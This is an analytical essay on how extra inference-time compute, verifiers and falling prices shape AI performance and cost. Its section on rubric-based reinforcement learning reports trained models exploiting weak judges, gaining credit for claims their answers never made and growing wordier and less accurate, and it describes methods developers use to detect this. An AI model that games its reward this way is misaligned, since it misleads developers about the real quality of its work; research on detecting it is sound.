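Newer models tended to gain less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers six models and just 12 FrontierMath problems. The trend fits the finding that newer models keep improving for longer within a single attempt. If it continues, generation speed will matter more, because a single long attempt will be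 the most productive way to use extra tokens but also the slowest.

The best mix can also depend on how hard the question is for the model. In older experiments with Google's PaLM 2, Snell divided 128 answers between successive revisions and separate attempts. The model did best on easy questions when all the answers were successive revisions, and on harder ones with a mixture, perhaps because a model that starts with the wrong approach needs a fresh start more than another revision. Choosing the mix by difficulty matched the results of separate attempts alone with as little as a quarter of the compute.

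Parallel attempts are also faster, which these scores don't measure. Ten attempts run at once, each with a tenth of the tokens, finish in roughly a tenth of the time that one long attempt takes. A customer in a hurry might prefer them even where they solve no more tasks.

### When do more agents slow a team down?

A team of agents can do better than separate attempts because its members can divide the groundwork and share what they find, though they also have to coordinate. Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2 managing more than a thousand subagents shows that large teams are possible, but we can't tell from the number alone how much the last 900 contributed.

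A small addition to Amdahl's law shows how coordination can limit a team. Take a project with 100 hours of work, of which five are serial, and suppose a lead agent needs 36 seconds to read each subagent's report and fit it into the whole. The total time in hours is

5 + 95/n + 0.01 × n

The project takes 14.6 hours with ten subagents and about seven with 100. With 1,000 it takes 15.1 hours, because the lead agent spends ten hours on reports. The project finishes fastest with about 97 subagents. The formula resembles the one for chips, where communication also grew until it outweighed the benefit of dividing the work.

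Teams can reduce the problem by adding layers of management. If every agent handles at most ten reports, three layers are enough for 1,000 subagents. Each layer adds six minutes, so the project takes about 5.4 hours. But every layer summarises the work of the one below and may leave out something another part of the team needs. The arrangement suits tasks with clear boundaries, such as testing a thousand separate functions, better than a tightly connected program, where a change in one part can undo work in another.

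### What fits into a month

How much room waiting time leaves for further scaling depends on the kind of work. An agent that writes without interruption for a month at 100 tokens per second produces 259 million tokens. At the ratio of written to total tokens that Artificial Analysis measured, this corresponds to about 27 billion tokens in total. At 750 tokens per second, the total would be about 200 billion. That leaves room for roughly one and a half to two more tenfold increases over the billion-token runs on MirrorCode.

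A model that writes half of all the tokens it uses, at 100 tokens per second, would use only about 500 million tokens in that month. An agent that stops for five minutes of tests after every 1,000 written tokens would write 8.4 million and use about 870 million in total, and faster chips would hardly raise that total. To use a larger budget within the month, these systems would have to divide the work among agents or shorten the tests.

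## Do the gains depend on answers that can be checked?

The gains depend largely on whether answers can be checked. Extra compute gives a model more candidate answers and more chances to revise them, which helps only if something can tell the good answers from the bad. A proof checker, a set of tests, another model or the model itself can do this. The gains have been largest where checking is easy and wrong answers almost never pass. In medicine and stock picking, where checking is hard, they have been small or too uncertain to detect.

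### 98% coverage and 41% accuracy

In the *Large Language Monkeys* experiments, the smaller Llama 3 model gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem without knowing the solutions. They took the most common answer, the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those ratings. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.5% of problems correct to 41.4%. All three methods stopped improving between 100 and several hundred attempts.

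Voting can't find rare correct answers, but a better verifier would have had correctly reasoned solutions to choose from. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions that led to correct answers on school-level problems, and the reasoning was correct in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved.

### How false positives limit the gains

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 1% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 100 right answers and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about half the time. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the same proportion of them are right.

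In general, let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and let the verifier accept right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are right is

ceiling = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how quickly a system approaches this ceiling if it submits a randomly chosen accepted answer. After N attempts,

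chance of submitting a right answer = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. With p = 1% and τ = 100%, the formula gives these results for three false-positive rates:

| Attempts | Coverage | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.2% | 44% | 61% |
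| 1,000 | 100% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |

The ceiling is lower on harder problems, as we can see by writing it in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (τ / f)

A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%) multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 100. If the model solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, an accepted answer is still wrong 99% of the time. Large numbers of attempts are meant to solve such problems, so each further tenfold increase in attempts needs a verifier with about a tenth of the false-positive rate. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted answers and found that, as expected, a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. Model judges underestimated how many were wrong.

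Rejecting right answers does much less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones, the model just needs about twice as many attempts.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect by corrupting a verifier. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school-level word problems. It scored 77% with a perfect verifier, 53% with 10% of the verdicts reversed at random, and 29% with 30% reversed. Simple voting, which needs no verifier, scored 46%, so using the verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed was worse than using none.

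### When wrong programs pass the tests

Software tests are a less reliable check than a proof checker but a more reliable one than a guess. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two sets of short programming tasks, each available in a version with a few tests per task and a version with many more. They used the version with fewer tests to accept or reject programs, then used the version with more tests to see which accepted programs worked.

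Accepted programs from weaker models failed the longer tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a program with a hidden bug does harm. Suppose the harm is twice the value of a working program. Accepting a program is then worthwhile only if it is more than two-thirds likely to work. With a 1% false-positive rate, this rules out every problem the model solves in fewer than about 2% of its attempts. After 100 rejected attempts, most of the remaining problems fall below that threshold, so it is better to give up. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten even though compute was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

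These results come from 2024 models and tests with known gaps, so better tests would raise the ceiling. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that a wrong program was more likely to pass the tests if a stronger model had written it. The accepted programs from stronger models can still be more reliable overall, because these models write fewer wrong programs. Where the verifier gave a score instead of a yes or no, the higher false-positive rate came from the acceptance threshold, which developers can adjust.

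Tests can also reject working programs. Brown and colleagues checked 122 programming contest problems with known solutions and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected at least one correct solution.

### Can a model judge do better?

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested several ways of choosing an answer with five inexpensive reasoning models. Each model wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, giving 500 cases. In 457 cases, at least one program was correct. Choosing the program that passed the most examples from the problem statement gave 453 correct submissions. When the same model read all three programs and chose one, only 376 submissions were correct. Many of these losses occurred because the model returned no choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total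 to 437.

Mathematics problems don't come with examples to run. Judging gave 186 correct answers out of 292 and voting gave 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voting also cost 12% to 21% less. The experiment used only three candidates per problem, so it can't show how well judging would work with thousands.

Models check answers better when they think for longer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in individual steps of difficult mathematical solutions. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's score from 61 to 75 out of 100, while combining several quick judgements didn't help. So inference-time compute can improve the checking of answers as well as the answers themselves, and part of a large compute budget may be better used for checking.

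Extra judgements add little partly because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote among judges can even make an accepted answer less likely to be right. Suppose half of all candidates are right, and each call to the judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time. A fifth of the wrong answers are plausible enough that each call accepts them 70% of the time, and the judge always rejects the rest. With one call, an accepted answer is right 87% of the time. With a majority vote over very many calls, the judge accepts every right answer but also every plausible wrong one, and the figure falls to 83%. Real judges met the condition for this effect on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA's science questions.

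A judge that beats voting may be better at answering the question itself, rather than at selecting among answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separated these two possibilities for questions about videos by allowing the judge to choose only from the existing answers. Selection still produced some gains, including one of 7.9 points over voting when the judge was a different model from the one that wrote the answers. But if the judge is much stronger than that model, it might be better to ask the judge directly.

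The gap between producing and recognising good work also appears in less structured tasks. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents organise scattered information into a hierarchy. For GPT-5.6 Terra, combining three runs changed the average score by −0.2 or +0.5 points, depending on the method. Using the reference answer to choose the best run for each task added 4.5 points, the most any judge could gain by choosing among those runs.

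### What it is worth to know that an answer is wrong

A verifier can also signal that a model should keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback by letting models submit repeatedly, with and without being told whether each answer was correct. The table shows how many points resubmission added to the first-submission success rate.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback | Clear effect of feedback? |
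|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | yes |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | no |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | no |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | no |

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools and could hardly test their answers. They kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions, most of them short. A user with a new question of this kind has nobody to tell the model when it is wrong, so users can't expect the 25-point gain, which shows how much a perfect verifier would help.

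Models can run their own checks on TerminalBench, and feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions they needed. They made 90% of their gains by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it. Feedback added little on FrontierMath, possibly because models can run code there too. But the experiment used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the 2.2-point difference amounts to about a quarter of a problem, and a substantial effect could have been missed.

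Larger token budgets also helped without feedback. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it. These gains are evidence that scaling can work without an outside verifier, but they are not conclusive because the scores count the best submission, which a user may be unable to identify.

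A perfect verifier doesn't help if the model never produces a right answer. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at finding the shortest route through a set of points. With a perfect verifier, its accuracy on an easier set of routes rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's. On a harder set, its accuracy barely improved. Across eight kinds of task, a perfect verifier raised every model's scores, so each model sometimes produced right answers that it did not give reliably.

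### Why HealthBench gained so little

On HealthBench, the models gave better answers when they tried again a few times, but thinking for much longer added little. Resubmission raised the share of attempts with an above-median answer by 14 points, and splitting the budget among ten separate attempts raised it by 28. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only a third of a point to their scores, because the models made 90% of the gains from resubmission within three submissions and their scores had levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

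These better answers are of little use to a patient who can't identify them. The models couldn't reliably identify them either, since they often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Missing knowledge may be part of the explanation. The models had no search tools, and if a model hasn't learned that two drugs interact, longer reasoning is unlikely to reveal it. Having the model check answers might not help either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at giving them.

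The grader may also have missed improvements. McFadyen and colleagues scored the answers with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model's verdicts on other medical answers with those of three leading models, and found that it disagreed with their majority on 17% of the criteria. McFadyen and colleagues verified that an unreliable grader doesn't explain the gains from separate attempts, but the grader could still have missed gains from longer attempts. Repeating the test with search tools and a stronger grader would help to tell these explanations apart.

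### More reasoning about stocks

Stock picks are harder to check than medical answers, because the outcome arrives days later and depends heavily on chance. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three small models rank 100 American stocks on each of 241 days in 2024, and varied how much the models reasoned. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest and held each position for five trading days.

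None of the nine main comparisons showed a reliable gain in returns after trading costs. In one repeated test, a low level of reasoning reduced DeepSeek-Flash's returns by 0.09 percentage points a day compared with no reasoning.

The study could easily have missed a valuable improvement. The largest estimated gain was 0.06 percentage points a day, or about 15% a year, but the margin of error ranged from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.20. Some comparisons also involved very little reasoning. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote only about 90 reasoning tokens per task. DeepSeek-Flash is the better test because it averaged about 22,000, and even its highest reasoning setting did not reliably beat no reasoning.

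The poor results may be due more to markets than to verifiers. Share prices already reflect most public information, and 13 of the 18 portfolios in the main comparisons lost money, so longer reasoning may have had little to find. Training on the task might help more than longer reasoning. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model had the highest score of six systems on 412 forecasting tasks, but a trained 8-billion-parameter model did worse than a simple rule that assumes recent trends will continue.

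### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics is at the other extreme. In Lean, a program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Alpöge and Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. At one line per second, a person would need almost 200 days without a break to read it, but Lean's community could certify it the day after its release.

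People still have to check that the Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. To do this, they have to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, a tiny part of the full formal proof.

For a proof checker, f in the ceiling formula is zero or very close to it, so the ceiling is about 100% however rarely the model succeeds. More search keeps improving results as long as it raises coverage. The checker can also verify individual lemmas, so the model doesn't have to get the whole proof right in one attempt.

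One success doesn't show how the chance of success grows with compute. Lean rejects false steps but accepts true lemmas that don't help prove the theorem, so the model or the mathematician still has to judge which ideas are promising.

### Rubrics, and models that learn to exploit them

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties of a good verifier. Its verdicts should match the truth, checking an answer should take far less work than producing one, and a model trained against the verifier should not be able to get false claims approved. The paper argues that only formal domains, such as proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules, have verifiers with all three.

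Developers are trying to use rubrics to extend checking to other work. A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one question, for example that an answer about a drug should mention its main side effect. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well this works by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in others. Three leading models from different companies then rechecked the judge's verdicts. These three models were an imperfect standard, but they agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another.

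With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply, but scores from the three leading models improved much less. Among the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

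The two judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a criterion or only mentioned the right topic, and they credited claims that the answers never stated.

Better judges can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including some piece of information. The trained model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and its answers became less accurate and less concise.

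Choosing among many candidates puts similar pressure on a judge, even without training. If true quality and the judge's scores both follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ, picking the highest-scoring answer gains ρ times as much as picking the best answer. The best of 1,000 draws lies 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so picking with a judge with ρ = 0.5 would gain 1.6 standard deviations. Under this assumption, a mediocre judge halves the gain, but the gain still grows as more candidates are added.

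The assumption is least reliable among the highest-scoring answers, where it matters most. If the judge greatly overrates a few bad answers, a larger sample is more likely to include one, which will then be selected. In their survey, Niu and colleagues describe a theoretical result that drawing more samples worsens the exploitation of an imperfect reward model's errors. A more cautious selection rule avoids this, but only under certain assumptions.

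Researchers have found ways to detect the problem earlier. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a widening gap between them as a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues use no second judge and instead compare how likely the model is to write a given answer with and without the rubric. When that difference stops shrinking, real improvement has usually stopped too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model begins to exploit them.

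Developers can use these methods to decide when to stop, but they need a more accurate judge to go further. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b cut the number of wrongly credited criteria by a factor of about seven. If a judge's false positives fell by the same factor when it chose among candidates, the odds formula implies that it could support about seven times as many attempts at the same reliability. A large improvement in the judge would therefore add a little less than one order of magnitude of useful compute.

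## How many more tenfold increases can be paid for?

A few very valuable tasks could receive about three more tenfold increases beyond the $10,000 that METR has spent on single runs. Ordinary work could receive one or two before an agent costs as much as the person who would otherwise do the job. Falling prices raise both numbers every year, though more of the fall comes from better models and software than from cheaper chips.

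### What $10 million per task would mean

Going from $10 to $10 million per task takes six tenfold increases. The table shows how many tasks a company could run per year at each price if it spent $50 billion a year on them. The figures are based on a price of $1 per million tokens, including input. That is close to OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra when an agent writes 1% of its tokens and rereads the rest from storage.

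| Cost per task | Tokens per task | Tasks per year for $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 million | 5 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 billion | 50 million |
| $100,000 | 100 billion | 500,000 |
| $10 million | 10 trillion | 5,000 |

A leading developer could soon have a budget of this size. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, though that includes training. Even $10 per task is a lot for everyday use, since the $50 billion split equally among a billion people would pay for five such tasks each per year.

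The supply of chips sets a similar limit. If an hour on one H100 costs $2, a $10 million task takes 5 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Those data centers could run about 3,000 such tasks a year if they did nothing else.

A single task could receive much more. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Using all of it for a month would cost about $2.2 billion at the same rate. The hardware would therefore allow two more tenfold increases above $10 million, if the work could be divided among that many chips and someone thought the answer was worth paying for.

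Noam Brown used the $10 million figure in a June 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. He said GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10, while a current model can do much more with $10,000 than with $10, and more again with $10 million. He was concerned about safety testing. Developers check new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, but most of their policies don't say how much to spend per task. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that these policies account for realistic high-compute use. A government or a well-funded criminal group may need only one success, so the relevant budget is what it could spend on a few tasks.

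Brown gave no measurements for $10 million. He cited AISI's finding that models were still improving at 100 million tokens, which cost about $100 at the price assumed here. He was therefore extrapolating across five tenfold increases in spending.

Brown thinks waiting is also a problem for ordinary use. He told No Priors that letting a model think for a week produces good benchmark results, but that most people work better by exchanging quick messages with it. One agent working nonstop for a month at the usual speed uses about 27 billion tokens, which cost $27,000, so spending $10 million in that month would take about 370 agents.

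### Longer tasks, or a larger share of a person's pay

A rising bill is a problem only relative to what the work would otherwise cost. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that longer tasks cost more whether an agent or a person does them, so an agent loses its price advantage only when its cost rises as a share of what a person would be paid for the same task.

Greenblatt expects each model's costs to double when a task is twice as long, as a human worker's do, up to a certain length. Beyond that length, the model needs disproportionately more compute. In his example for work that is easy to check, eight times as much compute might double the length of task a model can handle. The following table applies this to a model that costs 5% as much as a person on tasks of up to ten hours, with human work at $100 an hour.

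| Task length | Person | Model | Model's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $50 | 5% |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $400 | 20% |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $3,200 | 80% |
| 80 hours | $8,000 | $25,600 | 320% |

As task length grows from 10 to 40 hours, the cost rises by a factor of 64, which is less than two orders of magnitude, and the model loses nearly all of its price advantage. Suppose a better model keeps its costs proportional to task length up to 100 hours. A 100-hour task then costs $500, which is ten times the older model's cost for a 10-hour task but still 5% of the human cost. Developers could repeat this kind of progress without making the agent less competitive.

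Greenblatt thinks most progress in 2025 was like this, but that the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception that depended on much more compute relative to human cost. A reader of the essay proposed testing whether the cost of running models on these tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizons.

In a reply to Redwood Research, Ord pointed to real data that only partly fit this picture. In METR's tests, some models' time horizons at first seemed to grow faster than in proportion to compute. Judging by eye, Ord thought that the horizon sometimes grew as the fifth power of compute, so that doubling the compute would make it 32 times as long. This steep growth may partly come from how evaluators measure small budgets, because a run planned for a large budget has often accomplished little after its first few thousand tokens. Ord also noted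 that the curves of successive OpenAI models crossed, so the newer model was not always the cheaper one for a given time horizon.

### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

AISI's comparison of tokens with human working time is the best available test of Greenblatt's idea. AISI used 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag challenges. For each task, it plotted the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve it against the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grew with human time as a power law, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

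AISI's summary doesn't state which quantity is raised to that power. If tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, an hour's task needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a minute's task. If human time grows as tokens to that power, the hour's task needs 60 to 350 times as many. The graph has tokens on the vertical axis, which suggests the first reading. But AISI's examples are thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, a factor of about 1,000, which fits the second reading better.

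Under the first reading, a task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so the agent's cost relative to a person's falls or stays the same as tasks get longer. Under the second, it needs 10 to 27 times as many, and the agent's relative cost could nearly triple. In both cases, an exponent of exactly 1 means that token use grows in proportion to task length.

AISI also gives a figure of billions of tokens for a week's work. The next table uses the lowest value in each of AISI's three examples, again with tokens priced at $1 per million and human work at $100 per hour.

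| Human time | Tokens | Agent | Person | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 | $0.001 | $1.67 | 0.06% |
| 1 hour | 1 million | $1 | $100 | 1% |
| 40 hours | 1 billion | $1,000 | $4,000 | 25% |

Taken literally, these examples suggest that agents cost about as much as people on tasks of a week or two. But the examples are very rough, and at least one long run was much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost all of the gotree toolkit for $251, work that Epoch AI thought would take an engineer two to 17 weeks. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the run cost between 0.4% and 3% as much as the human work. On such a task, the budget could go through one and a half to two and a half tenfold increases before a person became cheaper.

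Because the sample includes only solved tasks, it probably understates how many tokens long tasks need. Suppose a set of 20-hour tasks needs between 10 million and 1 billion tokens each, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and every run stops at 50 million. Only about a third of the tasks would appear in the data. The median task in the data would need 22 million tokens, compared with 100 million for the median task in the full set. Some unsolved tasks may be impossible for these models at any token budget.

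Counting only the cheapest success also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

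For example, AISI says that a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At $1 per million tokens, if every run used its whole budget, each success would cost $40 on average with the smaller budget and $167 with the larger one. A buyer with many similar tasks to choose from would prefer the smaller budget. Someone who needs a particular task done might pay for the larger one, because repeating short runs may never solve it.

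### Where agents fall behind people with the same money

METR compared agents and people by giving both a budget in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", introduced in July 2026, is the budget at which an agent and human workers improve something by the same amount. The agent does better below that budget, and the people do better above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors, who recalled spending about 14 hours per 1% improvement on six of their records. It also had a model estimate the effort behind every record and used the interviews to correct those estimates. The combined estimate was about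 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed surprisingly stable while the training time halved.

Six models then tried to beat a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. Each attempt lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including the chips for experiments. METR repeated the agents' training runs, because small differences in training time can be due to chance, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest and found a speed-up of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and found about 1%. People would have been expected to find a 4% speed-up for $10,000.

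The newer models' gains grew roughly logarithmically with spending, into the thousands of dollars, whereas human progress was close to linear, so the curves had to cross. Running the agent again doesn't necessarily double the improvement, because the second run may find the same few changes as the first. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's.

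The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 per 1%, and $120 if they needed $1,000. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, since contestants also drew on published research. The starting record already contained some improvements found by AI, which left fewer easy ones for the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so today's horizons are probably longer.

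*When Agents Slow Down* reports a similar contrast in work outside machine learning. Past human contestants kept improving at a growing rate on the paper's scale, while the agents' improvement slowed.

A sensible buyer would stop paying the agent before it reaches its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 0.5% speed-up with its first $100 and another 0.2% whenever its spending doubles. Let g be the gain per doubling, in percentage points, and h the human cost of a 1% improvement. The agent's next dollar starts to buy less than a person's when its total spending reaches

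h × g / ln 2

With h = $2,500 and g = 0.2, this happens at about $720. By then the agent has found a 1.07% speed-up, which would have cost about $2,700 in human work. The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,900. But the buyer would get more by spending everything after the first $720 on people, provided people can still find improvements at the old price.

The price of tokens doesn't appear in the formula, so if tokens made up the agent's whole cost and became ten times cheaper, the buyer would still stop at $720. That $720 would buy ten times as many tokens, and the agent would find another 0.66%. When returns are logarithmic, a tenfold fall in price lets the buyer pay for exactly one more tenfold increase in compute.

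In METR's runs, however, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. If tokens were ten times cheaper, these attempts would cost only 9% to 27% less. For research of this kind, cheaper experiments or better choices about which ones to run would save more than cheaper tokens.

### Why estimates of falling prices differ so much

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three in eight months, or about five a year. At Epoch's estimated rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

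The fall may slow. Much of it comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and models below a certain size probably can't work well as general agents. Epoch AI also notes that these imitations tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the savings on real work may be smaller than on benchmarks.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar estimate from a larger dataset. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. For models that offered the best score at their price, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

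To find out where the savings came from, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models that anyone can download and run. Competition keeps the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware. For GPQA Diamond, the yearly factors are

1.43 (cheaper hardware) × 3.2 (better models and software) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

The uncertainty is large, since the 90% confidence interval for the total runs from 2.4 to 11.5.

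Other estimates are far higher. Epoch AI earlier found that the price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, including a factor of 40 for matching GPT-4 on a set of science questions. But reasoning models write many more tokens, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. If tokens become 40 times cheaper but a model uses eight times as many, the answer is only five times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues also started their data later, which left out a period of possibly unusual price cuts, and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

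Counting tokens doesn't remove the whole difference. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and still found that it fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The result depends on which score the models have to reach and which model reached it first. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates raised the average to a factor of 32,000 a year, largely because o1, the first model to reach one of the scores, was extremely expensive to run. Without that score, the weighted average was 27.

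Prices also fall faster for higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A newly reached capability is therefore likely to become cheaper quickly at first, but buyers shouldn't expect that rate to last for ten years.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on the three benchmarks. This cost can rise while prices fall because the newest gains take so much extra inference. If prices fall by a factor of ten but the last improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

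These figures are also relevant to Greenblatt's distinction. The questions in GPQA Diamond don't get longer from year to year, so a rising cost per question can't come from bigger tasks. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running that benchmark fixed, scores improved about half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified and AIME, the best models improved 12% to 14% faster than the trend with costs held fixed. Higher spending on the same questions therefore seems to explain much of the progress on GPQA Diamond and little of it on the other two, though this is a correlation and may partly reflect the use of larger models.

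### How quickly the average budget can grow

The total supply of computing power limits how much more compute the average task can receive. Epoch AI finds that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. It also finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in one year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

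Capacity growth of 4.6 times a year would allow a tenfold increase in work per task every 18 months if the number of tasks stayed the same. If the number of tasks doubled every year, each tenfold increase would take almost three years. If the number of tasks grew as fast as capacity, average work per task wouldn't increase, although a few users could still buy much more by outbidding the rest.

Much of this growth comes from spending, which can't keep rising so quickly for long. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Another tenfold increase from spending alone would require $10 trillion a year, nearly a third of the annual output of the United States. Computing power per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, better chips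 would take almost six years to provide a tenfold increase.

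## When do the competing projections say the gains will level off?

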